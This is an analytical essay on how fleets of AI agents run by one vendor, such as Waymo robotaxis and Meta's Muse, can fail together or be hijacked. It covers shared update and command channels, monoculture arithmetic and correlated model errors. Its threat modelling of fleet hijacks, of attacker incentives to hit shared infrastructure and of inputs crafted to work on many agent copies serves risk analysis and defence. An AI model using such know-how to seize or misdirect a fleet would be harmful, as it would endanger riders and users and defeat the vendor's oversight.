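# Correlated failure and hijacking in fleets of AI agents run by one vendor

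## What a fleet run by one vendor shares

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, in software or through a machine such as a car or robot, with little step-by-step human direction. One company can now run a very large number of agents at once, such as driverless taxis or assistants that shop and send email for their users. A fleet is all the agents that depend on one company's model, updates and servers, and that company is the vendor. Because the agents have so much in common, a single fault can stop them all at the same time, which is a correlated failure. A single intruder, or a single order from inside the company, can also turn them to a purpose their owners never accepted, which is a hijack. How bad either could get depends on what the agents share.

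*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents from other unsupervised software by who picks the method. The user of an agent sets the goal, and the AI works out the steps, changes them as new information comes in, and acts on outside systems itself, for example by making a payment. A thermostat also runs unsupervised, but it isn't an agent because its maker fixed the steps it can take.

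"Vendor" is harder to define. Several companies may adapt a model, usually on cloud computers, between the firm that trains it and the person who uses it, and Reed and colleagues point out that nobody controls the whole chain. Here, the vendor is whichever company keeps the power to update, instruct or disable the agents after sale. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, fills nearly every role because it builds the driving system, owns the cars and runs the service. A smaller firm that rents its model is also a vendor, but its fleet depends on the model's developer too. Rival fleets that run on the same rented model share any flaw in it.

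### The four shared parts

The model is the trained software that turns what a unit perceives into what it does next. Units running the same version share its weaknesses. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) call this "monoculture collapse" and list it among six ways that groups of agents under one organisation's control can fail.

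The update channel is how the vendor changes the software, model or standing instructions of units already in use. A change sent wirelessly to a vehicle or device is called an over-the-air update. Each update affects how the unit behaves until the next one arrives.

The back end is the vendor's servers that units rely on for computing, permission or help while they operate. The command channel is the route those servers use to send units live orders, such as to unlock, stop or start a task. These orders change what a unit does now but not its software. The same computers and radio link may well carry both kinds of traffic, so the difference is that a unit starts an exchange with the back end by sending a request, while the vendor starts one over the command channel by sending an order.

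### One car, one day

A Waymo car, for example, downloads a new version of its driving software over the update channel while parked at the depot overnight, so the model inside the car is now slightly different from yesterday's. In the morning a rider books a trip, and Waymo's servers send the car an address over the command channel. The car drives there using its own computers. Halfway there, a removal van blocks the street, and the car's software sends a request for help to the back end.

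In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven driverless-vehicle companies what happens next. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied by letter, as did Waymo, Tesla and others. At Waymo, a member of staff looks at the scene and suggests a path, usually within seconds of the request. Before the car drives round the van, its software checks the suggestion against current conditions and can reject it. Waymo wrote that the software resolves the vast majority of requests before anyone answers.

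According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 people worldwide were on duty for remote assistance at any given time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about one person for every 43 cars. Waymo gave the staff and fleet numbers in a letter to the Senate, but withheld its operator-to-vehicle ratio as confidential. A staff this small can serve the fleet only if the cars run into trouble at different times.

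If the car loses contact with the helpers, it drives only until it finds a suitable place to pull over. This is a minimal-risk stop, which a driverless car makes when it determines that it cannot safely continue.

All seven companies assured Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, his staff doubted this, citing a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus after a helper gave it wrong information. The incident shows that a car can follow advice as if it were an order, though one case does not show that the software's check usually fails. The staff also complained that none of the companies would disclose how often people step in.

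### How products differ

| | Personal software agent | Robotaxi | Private car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the model runs | The vendor's servers | Computers in the car | Computers in the car, usually with a human driver |
| How an update arrives | The vendor changes its own servers | Over-the-air download | Over-the-air download, often after the owner agrees |
| What it needs the back end for | Everything | Bookings, and help with confusing scenes | Little while it is moving |
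| Live orders it accepts | Any task the servers start | Destinations and, at some firms, door locks, reboots or slow remote driving | Typically unlocking, locating and the like |
| When the link fails | Work stops | The car pulls over | The driver carries on |

Personal software agents such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots are the extreme case, because the user has no copy to hold back from an update and no separate machine at home that could reject a bad command. Muse, released in September 2026, browses the web, sends email, books travel and buys things. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes it as proactive, meaning that it offers help and ideas unasked.

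Some of this may change in minor ways. Meta runs a "Muse Secure VM" to protect users' data and plans a "Confidential" version that would keep even Meta from viewing their content, according to a Ukrainian news report, *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* (Сизов, 2026). (A VM, or virtual machine, is an isolated computer simulated inside a larger one.) The Confidential version would not necessarily limit what Meta can change or command, which is what matters for hijacking.

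Among driverless vehicles, the command channel varies most. Tesla's letter lists the most commands. Staff can lock and unlock doors, reboot systems, change the destination and move the car a short way forward or back. As a last resort they can drive it themselves, taking over only at 2 mph or less and never exceeding 10 mph. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 had never used it outside training. Aurora designed its trucks to allow no remote control of steering, braking or acceleration. The newsletter Changing Lanes reports that the Chinese operators Baidu Apollo Go and WeRide let remote staff drive the vehicles. Someone who broke into the operators' system could therefore do much more at some of these companies than at others.

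### Separate failures, correlated failures and hijacks

If 500 robotaxis stop in one city on the same afternoon, a shared cause such as a bad update or a server outage is far more likely than 500 separate flat tyres or dead sensors. Such a cause is called a common shock. The result is a correlated failure, which means the cars fail together more often than they would by independent chance. This can happen without anyone intending it.

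Another possibility is that someone without authority sent every car an order to stop. In that case, the cars are working as designed. A hijack is the use of a fleet's own controls by someone its owners did not authorise, or for a purpose they did not accept. Under the second part of this definition, the vendor itself can hijack a fleet, and so can any government that can give the vendor orders.

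To bystanders, a failure caused by a bad update looks the same as a hijack, and for the first hour the two may look the same to the vendor too. The vendor can fix a bad update by sending a good one, but after a hijack it first has to find out who controls the fleet, because the intruder may also control the channel used to send repairs.

### How large the fleets are

Mark Zuckerberg said that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up a Muse agent between 8 September and 21 October 2026, and that a quarter of adopters use it daily, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*. That makes roughly 2.5 million daily users. Three weeks earlier, Hutchinson (2026) reported 5 million downloads in *Meta’s Muse app surpasses 5M downloads and 3M weekly users*, and The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* cited internal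 data showing that over 4 million people used Muse in some way each week and over 3 million gave it at least one prompt.

The number of agents acting at the same moment must be far smaller than any of these figures. If each of the 2.5 million daily users kept an agent busy for ten minutes a day (the ten minutes is an invented figure), an average of about 17,000 agents would be running at once.

Waymo's fleet is tiny by comparison and much better counted. It had about 4,000 cars in October 2026, with a plan for 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). The newest figure is 4,488, from two November recalls that each appear to cover every car Waymo has (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). A recall counts all vehicles that carry the software, including those in depots. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in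 California in September, about 51,000 a day, but nearly half of its miles there carry no passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Ride counts therefore understate how much the cars are out in traffic.

Whether the total number of units or the number in use matters depends on the shared part. A faulty update can reach every unit that has the software, so the relevant count for Waymo is 4,488. A server outage affects only the units operating at the time. For a hijack of personal agents, the total matters again, because an account that its owner has forgotten may still have access to the owner's email and bank card.

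### What central control is good for

The channels that can spread a fault through a fleet can also spread repairs quickly. In the summer of 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles because they might drive at speed into freeway construction zones. It put the share with the defect at 100%, as one would expect with shared software. Waymo began sending the fix on 16 June, and by 29 June every vehicle capable of driverless operation had it, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety. Waymo had no owners to notify, whereas an ordinary recall depends on owners bringing in their cars, which some never do.

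Central control also lets a vendor disable a feature before it has a fix. After a fault involving flooded roads, Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and changed the cars' maps. NHTSA recorded that all affected vehicles had this interim update by 20 April. Waymo began the formal recall four days later, according to the dates in Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*. In November, Rivers reports, Waymo stopped its cars from using freeways before it had a final remedy for cars that entered closed freeway lanes.

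A vendor can send a fix to its whole fleet quickly, but any flaw in the fix then reaches every car. In December 2025, Waymo filed a recall over cars that started moving again while a school bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out. Every affected car already had the new software when Waymo filed, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Eleven months later, NHTSA opened a query covering 2,895 vehicles because most of the reported incidents had happened after the date of the fix, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

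Sharing also saves money, though the amount is harder to estimate. Seventy helpers for 3,000 cars is one sign of the saving. Сизов reports that Meta expects to make Muse more than ten times as economical to run. On a shared back end, an engineer has to make such an improvement only once. A fleet of independently maintained agents would lose most of these savings. Breaking up the shared parts would also slow safety fixes, and any proposal to do so has to take that into account.

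### Why so much of the evidence comes from cars

Much of the public evidence about fleets concerns cars and robots, partly because of US law. Manufacturers must report vehicle safety defects, so Waymo has filed dated reports with vehicle counts, but software agents fall outside vehicle-safety law. Comparing the two is fair where their fleets have the same structure. Robotaxi fleets and fleets of personal agents both run a few versions of one model, take changes from one company and depend on its servers.

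A fleet of software agents can grow and change faster than a fleet of cars. Waymo needed 13 days to update its cars last June, and it needs factories to make more of them. Muse grew from zero to 10 million accounts in six weeks, and Meta can change the software behind all of them without sending anything to a user's device. A car also has its own computer, which can reject a suggestion or pull the car over when the connection drops. A hosted agent has no such second layer unless the vendor builds one on the same servers. Evidence from cars therefore probably understates how fast a fault or a hostile order could spread through a software fleet.

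The harm also differs. A robotaxi that stops in the wrong place can block an ambulance, and one that fails to stop can kill someone. An agent like Muse spends money and sends messages. Osmonbekov reports that the average purchase through it is over $200. A bank can reverse many wrong payments, but nobody can recall an email that its recipient has read.

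## The monoculture argument and its arithmetic

People worried about identical machines failing together long before AI agents existed. In 2003, the worry was about office and home computers running Microsoft Windows. They formed a monoculture, a population of systems so alike that one flaw affects nearly all of them. People debated the risk mostly without calculations, but simple arithmetic settles part of the disagreement.

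### The case against Windows

*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) called the dominance of Windows a danger to national security. Seven security specialists wrote the paper, and a trade group with a long record of criticising Microsoft published it. It cites an estimate that Windows made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002.

"CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly" argues that an attack on computers can threaten a whole society in only two ways. It can hit something unique and essential, such as air traffic control, or it can spread from machine to machine until it has reached nearly all of them. A government can protect a unique target by spending money on it. Spreading attacks are harder to stop because they run through millions of computers whose owners know little about security. The Slammer and Nimda worms, programs that copied themselves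 across networks, spread fast because they "did not have to guess much about the target computers".

Spare machines don't protect against a flaw they share with the machines they back up. A backup generator protects a hospital from a random breakdown because two generators rarely fail at the same moment, but a second Windows computer has the same security holes as the first. Geer and colleagues concluded that only a different kind of computer would help, and compared this to planting more than one crop so that a blight can't destroy the whole harvest.

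They also argued that Microsoft's code was unusually bad. They estimated that it was four to six times the size of competing systems, assumed that flaws grow with the square of code size, and calculated that it had 15 to 35 times as many. This is the weakest part of the report, since they had no count of actual flaws to check the estimate against. The rest of the argument doesn't depend on it, because even one rare flaw in well-written software is present in every copy.

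Their main proposal was that no operating system should run on more than 50% of the computers in a government or a critical industry. They also wanted Microsoft to publish its interfaces and offer Office on rival systems, so that customers could leave. They opposed splitting the company into an operating-system firm and an applications firm because they thought this would produce two monopolies.

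A fleet of AI agents differs from the Windows population of 2003 in a way that makes the problem simpler and probably worse. A flaw in Windows did its damage when a worm carried an attack from one computer to the next. In a fleet, the vendor's own update channel can deliver a fault to every unit, so nothing has to spread. (Attacks that do spread between units are a separate problem.)

### The objections

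The most common objection to diversity was its cost. In *Monoculture*, a printed exchange between Geer and Aucsmith (2003), Dave Aucsmith pointed out that airlines standardise their aircraft to make them cheaper to buy, run and maintain, rather than flying as many types as possible in case a design defect grounds one. Michael Gartenberg of Jupiter Research agreed, in InternetNews' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing*, that mixed systems would cost more and said they would still have security problems. The security engineer Marcus Ranum called the whole concept "ridiculous".

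In ACM Queue's *The Evolution of Security*, Geer granted that identical machines are easier to manage, perhaps easy enough to manage all of them by automation. But he argued that their shared protection then has to be flawless, whereas a varied population can survive with imperfect protection because no single attack will succeed against every member. His example was the honeybee. A queen mates with about 12 males on average, although this is risky for the hive, and her genetically mixed offspring catch infections as often as a uniform colony does but survive them much better.

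Another objection was that a uniform system is easier to patch. Geer heard this in a debate with Microsoft's Scott Charney and answered, as IT World Canada reported, that some users never install patches and their infected machines then cause trouble for everybody. The Slammer worm is a good example, since it struck six months after the patch for it came out. But Geer's answer mostly fails for a modern fleet such as Waymo's, where the vendor installs the patches itself. The better reply today is that the vendor can also deliver a bad update to the whole fleet.

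Schneier (2010), *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, is the most interesting critique because Schneier had co-written the 2003 report. He still thought monocultures were dangerous, but he now saw three problems with the argument, including the cost of diversity and the fact that computers running the same software differ in other ways, such as their firewalls, settings and patches. The Storm worm infected 1 to 10 million of the more than a billion machines it could have reached, or about 1% at most. The differences between machines are a strong objection for office computers but a much weaker one for robotaxis, because one company sets up all the cars and keeps them on nearly the same software version.

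Schneier also argued that "two is little better than one". South American potatoes survive blights because there are hundreds of varieties, but nobody can buy hundreds of operating systems. Scott Bradner (2004) had estimated that with ten unrelated vendors, one flaw would threaten about 10% of an organisation's machines, but he doubted that anyone could find more than three. He called the monoculture argument "accurate but irrelevant". Geer's own evidence gives some support to Schneier's point about two systems. He cited simulations from George Mason University in which the risk of general collapse jumped once about 40% of computers were alike. Under the 50% cap that he and his co-authors proposed, two systems could each have a share above 40%.

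The US Air Force took the opposite approach to the 2003 report and required nearly identical software on all its new desktop computers. *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider 2008) reports the findings of a 2007 workshop that examined this plan. (Fred Schneider of Cornell, who wrote up the findings with Ken Birman, is a different person from Bruce Schneier.) The workshop concluded that one standard configuration built by experts would help a lot against attacks that exploit an administrator's setup mistakes, but that the monoculture would worsen attacks that exploit flaws left by the software's maker.

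The workshop advised going ahead but adding artificial diversity, which randomly changes the internal layout of each copy of a program without changing its behaviour. An attack written for one layout will then usually crash a copy with a different layout instead of taking it over. Birman and Schneider, in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009), called this combination "a very sensible defense". Microsoft had already announced something similar for Windows Vista, and Geer, who had lost his job after the 2003 report, told eWeek that he felt "total vindication" (*IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia*, 2006).

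This defence has two gaps for a fleet of AI agents. It blocks a break-in by crashing the program, so a robotaxi fleet that resisted a hijack this way might still stop all over a city at once. It also doesn't prevent mistakes in the model's judgement, because the random changes are designed not to alter the program's behaviour.

### What correlation does to the count

In a fleet of N units, each of which fails on a given day with probability p, the mean number of failures per day is Np, whether or not the failures are correlated. Correlation changes how far the number of failures on a particular day tends to be from that mean. The usual measure of this is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Its square root, the standard deviation, is easier to picture because its unit is failures.

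A single unit contributes p(1 − p) to the variance. Two units that tend to fail on the same days contribute something extra, and the pairwise correlation r says how much. It is 0 if failures are independent and 1 if the two units always fail together or not at all. Each ordered pair adds r × p(1 − p), and there are N(N − 1) such pairs, so the total is:

Variance = Np(1 − p) + N(N − 1) × r × p(1 − p) = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

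The number of pairs grows with the square of the fleet, which is why a tiny correlation matters so much in a big one. With a million units and a failure probability of 0.001 per day, the mean is 1,000 failures in every row of this table:

| Correlation r | Standard deviation of daily failures |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | about 32 |
| 0.000001 | about 45 |
| 0.001 | about 1,000 |
| 0.01 | about 3,160 |
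| 1 (all or none) | about 31,600 |

A correlation of one in a million doubles the variance. At 0.01, which would be hard to notice by comparing any two units, the standard deviation is a hundred times what it would be if failures were independent.

Suppose the vendor employs enough people to deal with 1,100 failures a day. If units fail independently, that is almost always enough, because 1,100 is more than three standard deviations above the mean. If the units all fail together or not at all, the average is still 1,000 failures a day, but there are none on 999 days out of 1,000 and a million on the remaining day. About 69% of years would pass without a failure, and in those years this fleet would look much safer than one that loses about 1,000 units every day.

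The standard deviation can also mislead, because two fleets with the same one can carry very different risks. Consider two fleets of a million units, each with r = 0.01, a mean of 1,000 failures a day and a standard deviation of 3,160. In the first, about 11,000 units fail on one day in eleven, and none fail on the other days. In the second, about 990 fail on every ordinary day, and all million fail together roughly once in 270 years. The first pattern is a nuisance that the vendor can plan for, but the second could be a national emergency, and a decade of daily failure counts would probably contain no sign of it.

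For this second kind of fleet, r is very nearly the share of a unit's failures that come from the common shock. A correlation of 0.01 means that 99% of the failures are unrelated, and an engineer who studied them one at a time would correctly conclude that almost all have local causes.

### Why a larger fleet does not dilute a shared fault

The mean and standard deviation can both hide the worst day, so financial regulators often use expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst few percent of cases. In August 2026, Nagaraj and Lee, two economists in the Federal Reserve System, applied it to AI agents. Their paper, *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, examines how a fleet's expected shortfall changes as the fleet grows.

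In their model, the harm done by each agent has two parts:

Harm from agent i = aᵢ × M × B + eᵢ

B is 1 if a common shock arrives and 0 if it doesn't, M is the size of the shock, and aᵢ is how exposed the agent is to it, with an average of 1 across the fleet. eᵢ is the agent's private bad luck. Over a large fleet, the average of the private parts approaches their mean, as it does with coin tosses. The shared part still averages M × B, because every agent faces the same M × B and the average exposure is 1.

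In the worked example, the shock has size 1 and probability 3%, and the private harm has a mean of 0.15. The average harm per agent is therefore 0.03 + 0.15 = 0.18. The expected shortfall is the average harm per agent in the worst 5% of cases. In a large fleet, three of the worst five cases in every hundred contain the shock, so the expected shortfall is 3/5 + 0.15 = 0.75. A simulation with 2,048 agents gave 0.752, and adding more agents would not lower it. Without the common shock, the expected shortfall of a large fleet would fall to about 0.15, the same as its average harm.

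These figures are per agent. Total harm is worse, because doubling the fleet doubles the damage from a shock without changing the chance of one.

Nagaraj and Lee call their paper preliminary and speak only for themselves. They chose the numbers to illustrate the model and did not calibrate them to any real fleet. The theorem assumes that private failures are independent of one another and of the shock, and that the probability of the shock stays fixed as the fleet grows. They acknowledge that they adapted the mathematics from standard models of bank lending, and I see little to dispute in it. M and the probability of the shock are still unknown for a fleet such as Muse or Waymo, and the model provides no way to estimate them.

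### Why a larger fleet may attract attackers

This model fits a bad update exactly, because nobody times the fault to do the most damage, whereas an intruder does choose the moment. Freedom to Tinker (2004) had already described a "monoculture penalty" on popular software, which arises partly because common products are attractive targets.

Nagaraj and Lee turn this into a comparison of two attacks. The attacker can go after one isolated target, which is cheap and pays little. Or the attacker can go after the part that the whole fleet shares, which costs more and carries a higher risk of punishment but pays in proportion to the number of units. The shared part is the better target once the fleet is larger than:

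N* = (extra cost and risk of attacking the shared part + gain from the isolated target) ÷ gain per unit

Suppose, using invented figures, that each unit is worth $10 to a thief, an isolated target is also worth $10, and attacking the shared part costs $1 million more than attacking the isolated one, including the risk of punishment. The threshold is then just over 100,000 units. If the vendor's improved defences raise the extra cost to $10 million, the threshold rises to about a million.

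If the attacker can choose how hard to try, the probability of the shock rises with the number of units, because effort achieves more against a larger fleet and the attacker therefore tries harder. In the paper's example, the expected shortfall per agent climbs from 0.16 for a single agent to a ceiling of 1.15. It reaches that ceiling at only 100 agents, which is a good reason not to take the scale literally. The direction of the effect matters more, since it means that a larger fleet can be more dangerous per unit under deliberate attack, while being no safer per unit under accidental shocks.

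This argument depends on the cost of an attack staying the same while the prize grows. That is plausible for some attacks, since breaking into one update server takes about the same work whether it serves a thousand cars or a million. But a vendor with more customers also has more money for security. If every added unit raised the attacker's cost by at least as much as it raised the prize, growth would never make the fleet the better target. Nobody has published data showing which case is closer to the truth.

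Cost also matters less to some attackers than to others. A criminal who wants money will often prefer a small, easy target, while a hostile government that wants disruption may hardly care about the expense. In the paper's example, the government switches to attacking the shared part when the fleet reaches 5 agents, and the criminal switches at 36. Nagaraj and Lee infer that the record of past attacks, most of them by criminals, is a poor guide to the rare attack that would take down everything. This inference follows from the types of attacker they assumed, but it is still a reason to be careful about treating the absence of such an attack so far as proof of safety.

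### When one well-guarded vendor is safer

The strongest reply to the monoculture argument is that one vendor might guard its systems so well that the shock almost never comes. Schneier quoted the advice, usually credited to Mark Twain, to put all your eggs in one basket and guard the basket. Microsoft's history gives this reply some support. Securosis' *Ranum's Right, for the Wrong Reasons* (2010) noted that much of the 2003 argument assumed a company with "a culture of insecurity", and that Microsoft had since begun to take security seriously.

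Suppose a country has a million AI agents and can buy them from one vendor or from several smaller ones. The single vendor has excellent security and a 1% chance per year of a shock that disables its whole fleet. The smaller vendors are less careful, and each has a 5% chance per year. Suppose also that shocks at different vendors are independent. These percentages are made up for illustration.

| | One vendor | Two equal vendors | Ten equal vendors |
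|---|---|---|---|
| Average units disabled per year | 10,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Chance of any shock in a year | 1% | 9.75% | 40% |
| Chance that at least half the agents fail together | 1% | 9.75% | 0.006% |
| Chance that all of them fail together | 1% | 0.25% | practically zero |

On average, the single vendor does better by a factor of five, and it would do better whenever its chance of a shock was lower than the other vendors'. The two-vendor column supports much of what Schneier and Bradner said. Splitting the market in two makes a total failure less likely, but half the country's agents would fail together nearly one year in ten. With ten vendors, at least one has a shock in four years out of ten, but a very large shock almost never happens.

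So the choice depends on whether a failure of a million agents is ten times as bad as a failure of 100,000, or worse. If it is ten times as bad, the country should buy from the careful vendor. If harm grows with the square of the number that fail together, the ten vendors are slightly better, and the single vendor would have to be about seven times as safe as each of them to match them. For robotaxis, I think harm probably grows faster than the number that fail, because Waymo's small remote staff could not help a whole fleet at once, and neither could tow trucks or the police. Losses from stolen money are probably closer to proportional, at least until the banks' fraud departments fall behind.

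It is also very hard to know whether a vendor belongs in the first column. A vendor with a 1% yearly chance of a shock has a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one, and a vendor with a 5% yearly chance has a 60% chance. Ten years without a shock is therefore only about one and a half times as likely for the safer vendor, and no fleet of AI agents has been running at scale for anything like that long. Buyers have to judge vendors by audits and engineering instead of track records.

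The weak point in the case for ten vendors is the assumption that their shocks are independent. Ten brands that rent one developer's model count as a single vendor for failures caused by that model's flaws. Even separate models may not be enough. Nagaraj and Lee show that agents with nothing in common can still fail together if they copy one another more under stress, though they call that behaviour an untested conjecture. Researchers can measure how similar different models' mistakes are, and the value of buying from several vendors depends heavily on that similarity.

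## Why copies of one model make the same mistakes

A language model is a large set of numbers, called weights, that its developer fixes during training. The software that runs the model uses the weights and the text so far to calculate a probability for each possible next word, picks a word at random in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Two copies with the same weights and the same text calculate the same probabilities, so if training made a wrong answer the most likely one, every copy is more likely to give that answer than any other.

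The agents also receive much of the same text. The vendor puts the same standing instructions before each user's request, so any ambiguity in them affects every agent in the fleet.

Random word choice makes the copies behave differently, but it does little to protect a fleet. Suppose a model gets a certain question wrong nine times in ten. If a million agents each answer that question independently, about 900,000 will get it wrong, give or take a few hundred.

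In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), fifteen small models made rough numerical estimates, answering each question repeatedly. Each model's answers to a question varied almost independently around their average, with correlations between -0.01 and 0.03. But the average itself was often wrong, and because every answer shared that error, averaging repeated answers reduces only the random variation. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found an error correlation of 0.80 between repeated answers from one model, compared with 0.42 between answers from six different models of similar accuracy.

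Differences in context probably make copies of a model behave differently more than random sampling does. Reworded instructions or one new tool can change an agent's behaviour so much that Reid and colleagues treat the result as effectively a different agent for testing. Two people who use Muse have different emails and make different requests, so a mistake that depends on exact wording will affect one and not the other. The instructions and tools vary much less between users, because Meta supplies them.

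Shared instructions may also link mistakes on unrelated tasks. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of test questions that one model tended to get right or wrong together. Ali found none when the model drew each answer independently, but groups appeared when all the questions in a run shared the same worked examples or the same seed (the number that starts the random draws).

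### One fault in nearly 4,000 cars

Waymo's 2026 recalls are an example of this in self-driving cars. On 11 April one of its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into a planned freeway construction zone in Phoenix, and on 19 April the same thing happened five more times. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed freeway lanes. According to the filing with NHTSA, the software either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo judged that all 3,871 cars able to drive themselves on freeways had the defect.

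Those 13 entries amount to about one for every 300 cars. The filing mentions other events without giving their number, but most of the fleet evidently had the fault without showing it, because most cars never encountered the scene that triggered it. Twelve of the 13 happened on two days. When every unit has a defect but the trigger exists in only one place, the failures cluster there and are easy to mistake for local bad luck.

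The flooding fault appeared even less often. On 20 April an empty Waymo car in San Antonio detected floodwater on a 40 mph road, slowed down and drove in. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the flood swept the car away and that nobody was hurt. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes only this event, yet the recall covered 3,791 cars. The fleet's uniformity helped here, because Waymo could learn from one car's mistake that the others had the same fault.

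It is harder to know when such a fault has gone, because a fix that works on the scenes engineers have collected may not cover the next variation. Waymo's June software was meant to help its cars recognise construction zones, but cars entered closed freeway lanes again, which led to one of the two November recalls. The other recall was for cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals, Rivers reported. California had barred the cars from its freeways days before the recalls (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*).

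Geography limits the damage for self-driving cars. A closed ramp in Phoenix affects only cars in Phoenix, and only a very large storm can flood several cities at once. Personal software agents lack this protection. A false news story, a confusing change to a popular booking site, or an input that an attacker has designed to work on many copies can reach agents everywhere within the hour.

### Different models, similar mistakes

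A model bought from another company has different weights but still shares training data with the first, because developers draw on much of the same public text.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, gathered answers from more than 350 models and measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one set of 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options, the models' wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time by chance. On another set, where most questions had ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

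Multiple-choice tests may inflate these figures, since their writers usually include a tempting wrong option. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

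Open-ended tasks are closer to what agents do, and the problem looks no smaller there. Chen gave 330 maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all the models failed the same 17. He also tested 79 science questions with and without multiple-choice options. Every model got the same ten questions wrong without options, but with options, at least one model got each question right. In a large group of models, at least one will usually guess the right option, which can hide that none could work out the answer.

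Wrong answer keys would also look like shared mistakes. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* reports that removing the questions with suspect answers, about 5.5% of the total, changed the models' shared error by only about 5%. The average errors of different models still had a correlation of 0.83, or roughly 0.65 by methods less sensitive to extreme values.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar result for forecasting. Across 568 questions, the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The human range comes from earlier research, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

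In Chen's tests, errors were more correlated within model families than across them, at 0.53 against 0.46 on an easier mix of questions and 0.40 against 0.38 on a harder set. Kim and colleagues separated the effect of sharing a company from that of accuracy. On the three-wrong-options test, sharing a company raised agreement on wrong answers by 2.2 percentage points, while agreement rose by 13.5 points if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the other test, the company effect was slightly larger than the accuracy effect, at 6.6 points against 5.0.

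A lower correlation may not prevent many joint mistakes anyway. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, asked how often two models accept the same false claim. If each accepts a share p of false claims and their errors have correlation r, the answer is:

Both accept = p² + r × p(1 − p)

A buyer who accepts a less accurate model for the sake of variety can easily end up with more joint mistakes. Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If the correlation between their errors is 0.36, both models accept 9.8% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces that to 8.2%, but keeping it at 0.36 and lowering each model's error rate to 15% reduces it to 6.8%. The error rates are illustrative, but Gorbett and colleagues measured the two correlations in open-weight models, 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, using one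 method of reading a model's judgement from its internal activity. With that method, the actual rate of joint acceptance fell from 9.8% within families to 8.9% across them. With another method, it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

### The multi-version programming experiments

Software engineers ran into this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. This works very well if the versions fail on different inputs. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether they do by having 27 programmers from two universities each write, alone, a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. On a million random test cases, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

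Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI in place of the programmers. They made 69 attempts at the original specification, using 23 models, five coding tools (among them Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex) and three programming languages. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed a 200-case entry test. They ran these on a million random cases and counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 output bits differed from a reference program's.

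At least two programs failed together on 429 cases, whereas independent failures would have produced about 115 such cases. The excess was much greater within a single language. The 13 Pascal programs failed together on 419 cases, when only 3 were expected. The Python programs also failed together on 419 cases, as did the Rust programs, so almost all the joint failures probably come from one set of inputs.

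The main cause was a geometry mistake. The programs had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but for a long, flat triangle that circle is bigger than the smallest one that contains them, so these programs wrongly answered that the points didn't fit. Changing the tool helped only a little. When two faulty programs came from different tools, they failed on exactly the same inputs in 87 of 158 pairs (55%), compared with 34 of 52 pairs (65%) from the same tool.

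Programs can fail together even when their makers never communicated. The classic explanation, by Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee, is that some inputs are hard for everybody. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies it to AI systems that check one another's work. Suppose 2% of inputs are hard, and each of two programs fails on a random half of those and nowhere else. Each program then fails on 1% of inputs. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 0.01% of inputs. But both fail on a quarter of the hard inputs, which is 0.5% of all inputs and fifty times as many. Ghanem argues that shared training makes this worse because it also leads the models to treat the same things as normal.

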